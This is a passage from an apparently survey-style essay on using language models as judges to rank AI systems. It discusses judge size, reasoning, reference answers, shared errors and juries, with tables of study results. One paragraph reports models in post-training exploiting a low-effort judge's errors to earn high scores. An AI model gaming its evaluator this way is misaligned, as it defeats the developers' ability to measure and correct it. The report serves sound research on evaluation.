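Han and Kim found that the three judges tended to disagree with voters on the same comparisons. When none of the three declared a tie, all of them disagreed with the voter 15.8% of the time, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. The judges may share a bias, or some voters may have chosen an answer that most people would consider worse. Unusual votes probably explain much of the overlap, because the judges had only one wrong result in common across the 23 pairs of systems, where individual voters' errors mostly average out.

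Using more verdicts from the same judge did not solve the problem either. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts to reproduce the voters' preference reliably on 22 of the 23 pairs. Human votes were noisier, and 8 pairs needed at least 50 of them. But Sonnet failed on 6 pairs, Opus on 8 and Luna on 16, even with the largest samples available (at most 100 verdicts). Han and Kim conclude that a small set of human labels would be more useful, because it could show which judge suits the task.

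The results on replication depend almost entirely on Luna. Han and Kim had also planned to use a sixth judge, an open model, but dropped it after seeing the results of the three Claude judges. They disclose the change and give a logistical reason, but a fourth low-cost judge would have shown whether Luna was an exception.

### A reward model trained on the votes

Developers can also train a judge to predict popular preference. Arena (2026) launched such a system, AutoEval, in July to rate new models before enough people have voted on them. It uses a reward model trained on millions of votes from Arena's users.

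To rate a new model, AutoEval gives it real user prompts that other models have already answered. For each prompt, the reward model scores the new answer and an earlier one, and AutoEval converts the difference into a probability that people would prefer the new model's answer. This probability counts as a fraction of a vote. Arena then combines these votes with real votes on the other models and calculates the new model's score with its usual method.

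Arena trained a version of AutoEval on data up to the end of April 2026 and tested it on models released later. Its ranking had a correlation of more than 0.98 with the live-vote ranking. It picked the better of two models more than 90% of the time when their scores were more than 10 points apart, and every time when they were more than 15 points apart. When the scores were within 5 points, the live votes could not separate the models either.

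The correlation of 0.98 is not directly comparable with the taus above, but on closely matched systems the results for pairs are much better than those of general judges. On the Elo scale, a 10-point lead means people prefer the higher-rated model only about 51.4% of the time. GPT-4o's rankings were already much less reliable at a gap of 40 points. Arena also reports that its text reward model predicts individual preferences 8% to 10% more accurately than Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 do.

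AutoEval has an advantage over the general judges in the other studies because its prompts come from the same source as the votes and it learned from the users whose preferences it predicts. Learning from those users also means it will tend to reproduce their mistakes. Arena notes that users' preferences change over time and that differences between models become subtler, so the reward model needs continual retraining. Arena labels AutoEval scores as such and updates them once enough people have voted.

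## What changes when only the judge's capability changes

Han and Kim's two best judges were cheaper than the large Claude models they outperformed, but the judges also differed in age and training. Comparing models within one family isolates capability better. Even then, "more capable" can mean more parameters, a newer release, or more reasoning before the verdict, and these do not have the same effect.

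### Larger judges from one family

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax-M2 as judges on the same four datasets: 419 pairs from LLMBar, 1,997 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, 894 from PandaLM (another set of human-labelled pairs) and 200 technical answers from *Judge's Verdict*. The table shows how often the smallest and largest Qwen3 judges matched the labels, and the best result of any judge, including two judges from other model families.

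| Dataset | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 46.3% | 67.8% | 90.0% (GLM-5.1) |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.5% | 68.8% | 74.2% (MiMo-V2-Pro) |
| PandaLM | 77.9% | 76.9% | 85.7% (MiniMax-M2.7) |
| *Judge's Verdict* | 59.5% | 53.0% | 68.0% (GLM-5.1) |

Most of the gain on LLMBar came from the first increase in judge size, from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, which raised accuracy to 61.7%. This increase also had a significant effect on Chatbot Arena, but no later increase did on any dataset after a correction for multiple tests. The two declines are small enough to be due to chance. Results on PandaLM were flat even though the judges were still below the human ceiling, with a kappa of 0.75 between the best judge and people, compared with 0.92 between people.

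Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, found a similar curve with smaller steps. Their judges saw a question, the correct answer and another model's solution, and decided whether the solution was right. Each figure is the accuracy over 64,824 verdicts:

| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, one-word verdict | 67.9% | 84.1% | 87.6% | 89.0% | 89.5% |
| Qwen3, verdict after reasoning | 76.4% | 86.0% | 87.8% | 87.4% | 87.9% |

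When judges gave one-word verdicts, accuracy rose by 16 points as model size increased from 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters, but by only 2 points from 4 to 14 billion. Size predicts accuracy less well across model families. Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, was 88.2% accurate, compared with 86.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Phi-4-mini also had a higher kappa than GPT-4o mini in *Judge's Verdict*.

### From better verdicts to better rankings

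More accurate verdicts do not always improve a ranking. In *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025) tested six sizes of Qwen2.5 as judges. They compared each judge's ranking of 26 systems with Chatbot Arena's ranking, and its individual verdicts with a separate set of human votes.

| Judge size | Spearman correlation with the human ranking | Agreement with human votes |
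|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.09 | 36% |
| 1.5B | 0.33 | 37% |
| 3B | 0.82 | 42% |
| 7B | 0.83 | 45% |
| 32B | 0.90 | 48% |
| 72B | 0.88 | 50% |

The votes included ties, so random guessing would reach 33%. Always choosing the longer answer reached 42%, and no judge below 7 billion parameters did better.

The ranking improved most when the judge grew from 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The two largest judges ranked the systems about equally well, since the difference between 0.90 and 0.88 is well within the margin of error, although the 72B judge agreed with people more often. Once most pairs of systems are in the right order, further gains in agreement improve the ranking little. The 72B judge might still rank closely matched systems more accurately, but this comparison did not test them separately.

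Using more prompts also improved the rankings, though it did not change how often single verdicts agreed with people. Developers can therefore improve rankings by spending money on a better judge or on more prompts. If a judge's errors are random and it is right a share r of the time, a system's measured lead is its lead among people multiplied by 2r − 1. Suppose people prefer system X to system Y 55% of the time. A judge that is right 70% of the time will prefer X 52% of the time, and one that is right 80% of the time will prefer X 53% of the time.

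The number of questions needed to detect a lead is inversely proportional to the square of that lead. X's margin over an even split is 2 points with the first judge and 3 with the second, so the second judge needs 44% as many questions (4/9). Improving a judge's accuracy from 80% to 82% reduces the number by about 12%. If that improvement doubles the price per verdict, the money is better spent on more questions. That advice applies only when the judge's errors are random, because more questions cannot remove a bias.

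The prompt can matter as much as a step up in size. Salinas and colleagues searched 4,480 combinations of model, prompt and settings, and chose the best judge for each of three size limits. On Arena-Hard's prompts, the correlation with the human ranking was 0.81 for the judge below 10 billion parameters, 0.93 for the medium-sized judge and 0.86 for the largest. Twenty systems are too few to tell whether the last two judges differ. Arena-Hard's original judge, a version of GPT-4, reached 0.90 at about 100 times the cost.

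Larger models were usually better judges in this search, but the format of the verdict mattered almost as much as size. Scoring each answer from 0 to 10 worked best. Asking the judge to explain its choice or write its own answer first lowered agreement with people. These models were not trained to reason at length, so this result may not apply to newer judges.

### Bias in stronger judges

Stronger judges were also less biased in Yang, Hou and Yang's tests on LLMBar. Swapping the order of the answers changed 32% of Qwen3 1.7B's verdicts but only 12% to 15% of the MiniMax judges' verdicts. The measured bias towards answers with added filler fell from 0.55 to about 0.13. Across the eight judges, the more accurate ones tended to change their verdicts less often after a swap (correlation −0.96).

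Part of that −0.96 correlation is arithmetic. A judge whose verdict flips is right in only one of the two orders, so a judge that often flips cannot be very accurate. The figure also comes from only eight judges in two families on one dataset. Salinas and colleagues found a weaker correlation of −0.79 between flips and human agreement, among the configurations that reached the last round of their search. The direction is therefore probably right, but −0.96 likely overstates how closely the two are linked in general.

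Position bias persisted, and it did not fall with every upgrade. MiniMax-M2.7, the newest release, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places, the highest rate of the four MiniMax judges. Larger models were also not consistently less sensitive to wording. In *JudgeSense*, rewording the request lowered Qwen3's agreement with itself on relevance by 0.032 at 8 billion parameters, 0.004 at 14 billion and 0.036 at 32 billion.

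### Newer releases and more expensive models

Replacing a MiniMax judge with the next release changed accuracy by at most 2.2 points. None of the nine changes was statistically significant, even before correcting for multiple tests. MiniMax trained these models mainly to work as agents, so a new release could be better at agent tasks without being a better judge.

Moving to a newer generation of model helped more in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025). Four Gemini models graded the relevance of passages to search queries on a four-point scale, and the researchers compared these grades with those of human assessors. They also compared rankings of 14 search systems. Each table cell gives results for the 2019 and 2020 query sets.

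| Judge | Kappa, four grades | Kappa, relevant or not | Tau, 14 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1 Nano | 0.00 / −0.01 | 0.01 / 0.00 | −0.25 / 0.01 |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 0.14 / 0.14 | 0.34 / 0.27 | 0.08 / 0.12 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.27 / 0.23 | 0.46 / 0.37 | 0.03 / 0.14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.20 / 0.19 | 0.46 / 0.36 | 0.08 / 0.14 |

Both 1.5 models agreed with people better than the older Pro did, but the cheaper 1.5 Flash agreed better than 1.5 Pro on the four-grade scale. That advantage almost disappeared when the researchers merged the grades into "relevant" and "not relevant", so 1.5 Pro identified relevant passages about as well as Flash but set the boundaries between grades differently.

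Balog and colleagues describe 1.5 Pro as the best overall at ranking the systems. It beat Flash by only two of the 91 pairs of systems in 2019 and had no advantage in 2020, so these results are not good evidence that the larger model ranks better.

Gemini 1 Nano's grades matched people's no better than chance, so it could not rank the systems at all. The three larger judges ranked them badly mainly because of a bias that the upgrades did not remove. Six of the 14 systems were artificial rankings made from the human grades, one perfect and five with deliberate errors. Most of the others used language models to order the passages. On the 2019 queries, the perfect ranking scored 0.89 under human grades, and the system using Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.75. Under Gemini 1.5 Pro's grades, they scored 0.86 and 0.95, which reversed their order.

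The judge and the other model may assess relevance in the same way. Having Gemini rewrite the passages did not raise their grades, so the judge did not simply favor text written by models. On the six artificial rankings alone, the three larger judges had the same taus, 0.60 and 0.87.

Another way to improve a weak judge is to have it debate a stronger one. Yang, Hou and Yang paired Qwen3 4B with GLM-5.1 on LLMBar, and the pair's final verdicts were right 89.7% of the time. GLM-5.1 alone was right 90.0% of the time, so the debate was no more accurate than the stronger judge. When the software couldn't read a first verdict, it counted it as a vote for answer A, and it didn't record how often this happened. Some of the apparent improvement during the debate may therefore come from correcting these misread verdicts.

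### More reasoning before the verdict

Some models can judge with or without a reasoning stage, so researchers can change the amount of reasoning and keep the model the same. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, did this with three sizes of Qwen3 on the four parts of RewardBench. The table shows accuracy without and with reasoning:

| Judge | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Maths and code |
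|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 64% → 83% | 45% → 47% | 48% → 48% | 52% → 70% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86% → 93% | 47% → 60% | 72% → 72% | 66% → 87% |
| Qwen3 4B | 95% → 96% | 60% → 79% | 84% → 88% | 77% → 96% |

For the 4B judge, reasoning raised average accuracy by 10.5 points and used 1.8 times as much computation. Adding seven worked examples to the prompt instead raised accuracy by only 4.5 points and used eight times as much. With reasoning, the judge also kept the same verdict 91% of the time when the answers were swapped, up from 83%.

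Reasoning made up for smaller size on some tasks but not others. The 1.7B judge with reasoning beat the 4B judge without it on maths and code (87% against 77%) but was still far behind on safety (72% against 84%). A detailed rubric worked better on safety, raising the 4B judge's score to 95% without reasoning. The smallest judge did slightly worse than chance on hard chat and safety, with or without reasoning.

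Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, found the same pattern with Qwen3 judges of up to 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks. Reasoning helped most in maths and code. It helped little on safety and knowledge and sometimes lowered accuracy. In some of the failures, reasoning led the judge to consider something irrelevant. Larger judges gained less because they were already more accurate without reasoning.

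*SLMJury* seems to contradict this. One-word verdicts matched or beat reasoning on maths for 8 of its 13 judges, while reasoning did better on general tasks for 8 of 13. The maths result is probably because the judges were given a reference answer and only had to compare it with the answer in the solution, while Jayarao and colleagues' judges had to work out which answer was right.

But Laddha and colleagues also gave their judges the correct answer on general tasks, and reasoning still raised Qwen3 4B's score from 71% to 95% on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can identify the noun a sentence refers to. The prompt for one-word verdicts also told judges to look only at the final answer, so the two conditions differed in their instructions as well as in the amount of reasoning.

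A judge that reasons less may be good enough for ranking but not for training. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared fine-tuned judges with three levels of reasoning effort. More effort brought their verdicts closer to those of a "gold-standard" judge. Models trained with the low-effort judge quickly earned high scores from it, but they exploited its errors to do so more often than models trained with the medium-effort judge. Ranking doesn't train systems to exploit a judge's errors unless developers also use the judge to improve the systems.

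### How trained judges age

A judge's accuracy can also fall when the judge stays the same and the systems it judges improve. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this with three open models of 8 to 24 billion parameters. They trained each model to judge answers from older systems, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style maths problems, then tested it on answers from newer systems, which solved 42% to 50%. Every test pair contained one correct and one incorrect answer from the same system.

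All nine judges, three training methods for each model, were less accurate on the newer systems' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. This drop alone does not prove that the judges' training had become outdated, because a stronger system's mistakes may be harder for any judge to spot. Better evidence is that judges trained on the newer answers were 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate than those trained on older answers, on the same test pairs from newer systems.

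On answers from older systems, the new judges were at most 3.3 points less accurate than the old judges, and three of the nine were slightly more accurate. Developers may also not need to train a new judge from scratch. Giving an old judge further training on newer answers reduced its loss of accuracy on them from 5.5 points to 2.9 for the Llama judge, from 1.6 to 0.4 for Ministral and from 3.2 to 0.8 for Mistral.

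New questions caused larger losses than new systems. Almost every judge did worse on questions it had not been trained on, and the largest model, Mistral-24B, lost the most, up to 10.2 points. A larger trained judge is therefore not necessarily a safer choice for a new benchmark.

None of the test pairs compared an old system with a new one, so the study does not show that an ageing judge favours either. But the judge's error rate varies with the system it is judging, and uneven errors can reverse a ranking. A developer who has long used the same trained judge should check it on the newest systems' answers before adding those systems to the ranking.

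### Where gains are steep, flat or reversed

The same three patterns appear in much stronger judges. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had three GPT-5.6 models judge records of AI agents using a computer. For each step, the judge had to say which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was possible, and whether the agent made progress on or completed it. The table shows average agreement with human labels at three of the six levels of reasoning effort, on a measure that gives rare and common labels equal weight. A second person scored 95.4.

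| Judge | No reasoning | Medium | Maximum | Cost at maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.0 | 71.3 | 75.7 | $15 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 77.2 | 76.2 | 80.9 | $155 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8 | 80.1 | 82.0 | $250 |

At maximum effort, Terra scored 5.2 points higher than Luna but cost ten times as much. Sol scored only 1.1 points higher than Terra and cost 60% more. A ranking of agents would depend mainly on the share of subgoals each completed. Luna's estimate of that share was off by an average of 10.4 points per task, Terra's by 7.6 and Sol's by 7.0, compared with 4.0 for a second person.

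More reasoning made Sol worse on one question, whether a subgoal was possible. Its agreement with people fell from 67.5 without reasoning to 61.9 at maximum effort. People labelled 15.3% of the subgoals impossible, while Sol labelled 9.7% impossible without reasoning and 5.1% at maximum effort. Sol was already too optimistic, and longer reasoning made it more so.

A reference answer can remove most of the advantage of an expensive judge. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave judges a correct solution and 200 proofs to mark. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with human graders' pass-or-fail decisions on 87.5% of the proofs (kappa 0.72) for $0.32 in total, and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed on 85.5% (kappa 0.68) for $32.45. The 87.5% came from GPT-OSS-120B's best run, and its average over four runs was 85.1%. Naik and colleagues, whom Grayzel cites, found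 that without a reference solution, cheap judges were about 10% less accurate than frontier models.

The expensive judges still agreed more closely with the human marks on how good a proof was, with a Spearman correlation of 0.70 to 0.72, compared with 0.62 to 0.68 for the three cheap judges. Opus might therefore help a developer who averages marks for partly correct proofs, but it may not help one who only needs to count correct proofs.

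In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) also found that extra reasoning made almost no difference when judges had a reference answer. Ten recent models judged 600 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test. Their accuracy was between 92.7% and 98.3% in all 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort, and lowering the effort changed it by about 0.1 percentage points. The accuracy figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers took the majority verdict as correct whenever at least 90% of the combinations agreed.

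Judges with similar accuracy made different kinds of errors. On the 124 answers where agreement was nearly complete, Gemini 3.7 Flash erred only by passing wrong answers, while GPT-5.5 erred only by failing correct ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, so Flash may have favoured a related model.

Differences in leniency hardly changed the ranking in *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning. Judges from two other providers gave higher scores than the original judge, but by a roughly constant amount. Across 16 models, the average scores from Gemini 3.1 Pro and the original judge had a Spearman correlation of 0.94. It would be reasonable to choose between such judges by price, provided that they don't share a bias.

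An apparent plateau can also come from the human labels. In Narayanan's tests, making the judge 64 times larger did not close the gap between its scores and the crowdworkers' scores.

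## Tests against known correct answers

Testing a judge against an answer key can reveal mistakes that it shares with human raters, such as preferring a readable proof with a sign error to a correct one. Comparing the judge with those raters cannot reveal these shared mistakes. Tests with an answer key work only for tasks like maths, code, exam questions and some agent tasks, so they show little about whether a judge recognises good writing.

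### JudgeBench in 2024 and 2026

In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) argued that crowdworkers cannot reliably check answers to hard questions. They took questions with known answers from existing tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding, and had GPT-4o answer each one several times. They kept those it got right on some attempts and wrong on others, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. Both answers in a pair come from the same model, so style gives the judge few clues. The test has 350 pairs.

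Each judge saw every pair in both orders and got credit only if it chose the correct answer both times, or chose it once and called a tie the other time. GPT-4o scored 56.6%. A judge that tossed a coin each time would score only 25%, and one that always chose the first answer would score 0%, so Tan and colleagues are too harsh when they describe GPT-4o's result as barely better than guessing.

The scoring rule also favours reward models, which score each answer separately, so changing the order of the answers doesn't change their verdict. They would get 50% by guessing. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.3%, while Llama 3.1 8B itself scored 40.9% as an ordinary judge. That gap is probably due partly to training and partly to the scoring rule.

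Models that reason before answering did best in 2024 and early 2025. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 70.6% at low reasoning effort, 76.6% at medium and 80.9% at high.

By late 2026, the best judges made few errors on these pairs. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) measured accuracy of 94.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93.1% for GPT-5.6, both with reasoning. GPT-5.6 without reasoning scored 84.4%, and the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 70.1%. These figures average the judge's probabilities over both orders of the answers, which is more lenient than the 2024 rule. The difference is small for the two best judges, because swapping the answers changed at most 2.6% of their verdicts.

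The wrong answers in JudgeBench come from GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so a judge that scores 95% may still miss the mistakes of today's strongest systems. Tan and colleagues also built 270 pairs from the answers of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a stronger model. Claude's own accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs to 44.8% on these. Four of the fast judges that Subramanian tested in 2026 also did worse on the Claude pairs, scoring 74% to 78%, compared with 81% to 85% on GPT-4o's. The mistakes of the new systems that developers want to rank are likely to be even harder to spot.

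### Solving a question and judging its answers

Tan and colleagues also had four of their judges answer the questions. Overall, the models were about as good at solving as at judging. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.6% and 64.3%. But in maths, GPT-4o solved 59% of the questions and judged 75% of the pairs correctly, so mistakes there seem easier to spot than to avoid. In coding, Claude solved 88% of the questions but judged only 64% of the pairs correctly.

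Four averages are weak evidence that a judge must be able to solve the task. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested the link between solving and judging on individual questions. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, and the researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200, and experts marked the 1,200 answers as right or wrong. Five of the six models then acted as judges, so the researchers knew which questions each judge had answered correctly.

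The table shows each judge's kappa with the experts when it had to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer:

| Judge | No reference, question it could answer | No reference, question it could not answer | Expert reference, question it could answer | Expert reference, question it could not answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
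| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.67 | −0.08 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, every judge did much worse on the questions it could not answer, where Phi-4 did no better than chance. An expert reference removed most of this gap for the stronger judges, so harder questions having answers that are harder to judge may explain part of the gap, but not all of it.

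This suggests how greater capability improves a judge. GPT-4o answered 68% of the finance questions correctly and Qwen2.5 7B only 46%, so fewer of GPT-4o's verdicts were close to guesses.

### Shared mistakes

A judge that cannot answer a question may do worse than guess, because if it makes the same mistake as the system, it will mark the wrong answer as correct. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models share mistakes, using the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on the HELM leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they picked at random among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with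 13% expected by chance.

Models from the same developer shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even those with different developers and designs. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A developer could easily choose one to judge the other, assuming they were independent. Some of the agreement between accurate models may come from errors in the answer key, since models that give the right answer to a question with a faulty key are all marked as making the same mistake.

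Kim and colleagues then took the most accurate model from each developer as a judge and marked other systems by whether they matched its answers, as in Dorner and colleagues' first proposition. This gives

judge bias = share of questions with the same mistake − share that the system gets right and the judge gets wrong

A weak system makes many mistakes that the judge may also make, and it seldom gets a question right that the judge gets wrong. The judge therefore accepts more of its wrong answers than it rejects of its correct ones, and overrates the system. When the system is stronger than the judge, the judge's more frequent error is rejecting correct answers, so it underrates the system. The HELM data showed this pattern for each judge, and some judges overrated models from their own developer by especially large amounts.

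The effect on a ranking depends on where the systems stand relative to the judge. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 questions right. Four unrelated systems repeat its mistake on roughly 60% of the questions that both get wrong, while system E, from the judge's developer, does so on about 90%:

| System | Right where the judge is right | Right where the judge is wrong | Same mistake as the judge | True score | Score from the judge |
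|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 56 | 4 | 10 | 60 | 66 |
| B | 71 | 7 | 8 | 78 | 79 |
| C | 74 | 10 | 6 | 84 | 80 |
| D | 78 | 18 | 1 | 96 | 79 |
| E | 74 | 8 | 11 | 82 | 85 |

B, C and D have true scores between 78 and 96, but the judge scores them within a point of one another. It ranks C above D, although D's true score is 12 points higher, and it ranks E first, although E is third by true score. A, which is far below the judge's own level, still comes clearly last. The same judge could rank a group of weak systems quite well.

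These judges answered the questions without reading another model's reasoning, so a judge that checks an answer step by step may do better. The judges in *No Free Labels* did read the answers and still did badly on questions they could not solve, which suggests that checking step by step will not avoid the problem entirely.

Kim and colleagues recommend measuring each judge's error on each system against correct answers. This takes many expert labels when the system is at least as capable as the judge, because using the judge can then at best halve the number needed.

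### What a reference answer changes

A judge given a correct reference does not have to solve the question itself, and its own answer is a poor substitute. When GPT-4o used its own answer as the reference, its kappa rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it could answer but fell from 0.30 to 0.16 on questions it could not.

Krumdick and colleagues conclude that a small judge with expert references can beat a large judge without them, and their figures support this. Each judge has one kappa for the questions it could answer and another for those it could not. Averaging the two, weighted by the share of questions in each group, gives about 0.71 for Qwen2.5 7B with expert references and 0.65 for GPT-4o with its own references. These averages are approximate, because kappas do not average exactly. GPT-4o scored lower only because of the questions it could not answer. With expert references its average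 would be about 0.89, so a stronger judge still helps when the reference is good.

A reference answer has to be correct to help a judge, but an expert does not have to write it. Krumdick and colleagues tested this with all five judges on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. Kappa was 0.46 without a reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's verified answer and 0.69 with an expert's answer. It was 0.21 with a deliberately wrong reference.

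Unchecked references can be wrong. GPT-4 wrote the references for the 40 MT-Bench questions, and 15 of those references had a wrong answer or faulty reasoning. Checking a model's solution should still take less time than writing one, since each finance question and its answer took about an hour to write and verify.

Wrong references can also consistently favor some systems in a ranking. When a reference is wrong, every system that answered correctly loses a point, and any system that made the same mistake may gain one. If one model writes all the references, systems that share its mistakes will benefit throughout the test, even when the judge comes from another company.

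### Fast judges with a borrowed solution

Subramanian tested how much reference answers can help the cheapest judges. He compared 14 typed decision models, which answer without writing anything, with larger models that can reason. Without references, the decision models scored between 66.6% and 84.6% on JudgeBench. GPT-5.6 with reasoning then wrote a short reference answer for each question, and the decision models checked whether each system's final answer agreed with it. With these references, 11 of the 14 scored between 90.3% and 93.4%, with no statistically significant difference from Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 with reasoning.

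This works only if GPT-5.6's solutions are right, but it is much cheaper than having GPT-5.6 judge every answer. In another test, judges had to pick a correct answer from sixteen attempts at the same question. With a reference, Jev, one of the decision models, succeeded on 90.8% of questions, at a total cost of about half a cent per question. GPT-5.6 with reasoning succeeded on 91.2% when it graded all sixteen attempts itself, at about eight cents per question. Without reasoning, its success rate fell to 74.4%. Using references also saves money when ranking systems, because one reference can be used for every system that answers the question.

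References did not help on every task. RewardBench 2 includes many requests with no single right answer, and 11 of the 14 decision models did worse on it with a reference than with a checklist of yes-or-no questions. On requests with precise instructions about the form of the answer, the small model Kev-4B chose the best of four answers 28% of the time with a reference and 50% with a checklist. Two answers can reach the same conclusion even if only one follows the instructions. Even on JudgeBench, Kev-4B with a reference was still well behind Opus on code.

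### Reasoning or size

Kev-4B could trail the best judges because it is small or because it does not reason. To separate the two explanations, Subramanian compared it with Qwen3.5-4B, an ordinary language model of the same size from the family on which Kev-4B is built. These are their results on JudgeBench, with two larger models for comparison:

| Judge | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
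| Kev-4B, choosing between two answers | 66.6% | – |
| Kev-4B, with a checklist | 68.3% | – |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 65.6% | 84.0% |
| GPT-5.6 | 84.4% | 93.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 94.7% |

Without reasoning, Qwen3.5-4B was about as accurate as Kev-4B. With reasoning, it matched GPT-5.6 run without reasoning, but a typical verdict took 117 seconds on a laptop, compared with 0.7 seconds for a request to Kev-4B. Increasing Kev's size from 4 to 9 billion parameters added at most 3 points.

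Subramanian attributes the small model's deficit mainly to missing reasoning, not size. Reasoning accounts for about 16 of the 26 points between Kev-4B with a checklist and Opus. The remaining 11 points separate a small model that reasons from a frontier model that reasons, so greater capability still matters. The comparison is slightly uneven because Qwen3.5-4B with reasoning judged each pair in only one order.

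A more capable judge therefore helps most when it must solve the task itself. A larger model and more reasoning both make the judge more likely to find the right answer, and its verdicts are much more reliable when it does. With a correct reference in the prompt, the judge has less to work out. The gap between the best and worst of the 14 decision models shrank from 18 points to 11 when they had references. For a test with checkable answers, a developer will often gain more by spending money on one reference per question, written by a strong model and verified by a person, than by using the strong model for every verdict.

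### An apparent ceiling in judging agents

Judges of AI agents seem to be an exception. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 3,808 tasks in which a system must plan a series of calls to software tools. In one task, a user asks whether a purchase of $184.73 is unusual for them. The correct plan checks the time and amount of the purchase separately, then combines the two results into one score.

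Each task has an easy, a medium and a hard version, with vaguer requests in the harder versions. Five systems wrote plans, and a program compared each plan with the correct one on four criteria: the choice of tools, their inputs, the order of the calls and whether the plan covered the whole request. Six judges, from GPT-OSS-20B to GPT-5.4, scored each plan on the same criteria, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each. The match between judge and program is 100% minus the average difference between their scores.

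Verma and colleagues report that all six judges, whatever their size, scored between 77% and 82% on the hard versions when the prompt didn't include the correct plan. Individual results range from 69% to 85%, but most of that variation comes from which system wrote the plans. Averaged over the five systems, the best and worst judges are less than 2 points apart.

The prompt probably explains much of this apparent ceiling. When it did not include the correct plan, it made full marks the default score. A judge that gave every plan full marks would match the program exactly as well as the plans deserved:

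| System that wrote the plans | Match if every plan got full marks | Average match of the six judges |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.5% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.0% | 81.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9% | 79.5% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.5% | 70.6% |

On the plans from Llama 3.3 70B, the six judges did no better than a judge that never found a fault. Such a judge would give all five systems the same score, so an 84% match is no evidence that a judge can rank them.

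Verma and colleagues also tried a prompt that made half marks the default. The average match rose by 4.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 5.6 points for SmolLM3, the two smallest systems, but by at most 1 point for the other three. They conclude that task difficulty is the main cause of the ceiling for capable systems. That may be true, but the average match can't confirm it, because when most plans are good, a judge can score well without finding the bad ones. A better test would measure whether larger judges are better at telling good plans from bad ones.

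Showing the judges the correct plan had mixed effects. Across the four systems other than GPT-5.4, it raised QwQ-32B's average match with the program from 85.6% to 89.1%, but lowered GPT-5.4's by 1.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 3.9. Gemini matched the program at least as well when given the correct plan for a different task, so it does not seem to have compared the plans carefully. Turning reasoning on or off changed the results of QwQ-32B, the only judge tested both ways, by at most 0.3 points.

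Some of the judges' errors are also debatable. In the purchase task, Llama 3.3 70B checked the amount before the time. The order of these two steps does not affect the result, and QwQ-32B gave the plan full marks for order. The program compared the calls position by position and gave it 0.33. A person who reviewed 480 of the program's scores agreed with 93% of them, so such cases are uncommon. However, an answer key that lists only one of several good plans will penalise a judge for recognising the others.

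## Panels of judges and statistical corrections

A developer who does not trust any single judge can have several judges grade every answer and combine their verdicts. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) argue in *Replacing Judges with Juries* that the judges on such a panel should come from different model families. If each judge favours systems from its own family, combining their verdicts should dilute each preference.

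Suppose three judges from different companies each overrate their own company's system by 6 points and score everything else correctly. Averaging their scores raises each of those three systems by 2 points, so their order stays right. A fourth company's system, with no judge on the panel, gains nothing and ends up 2 points too low relative to those three. The panel therefore only reduces the bias, from 6 points to 2.

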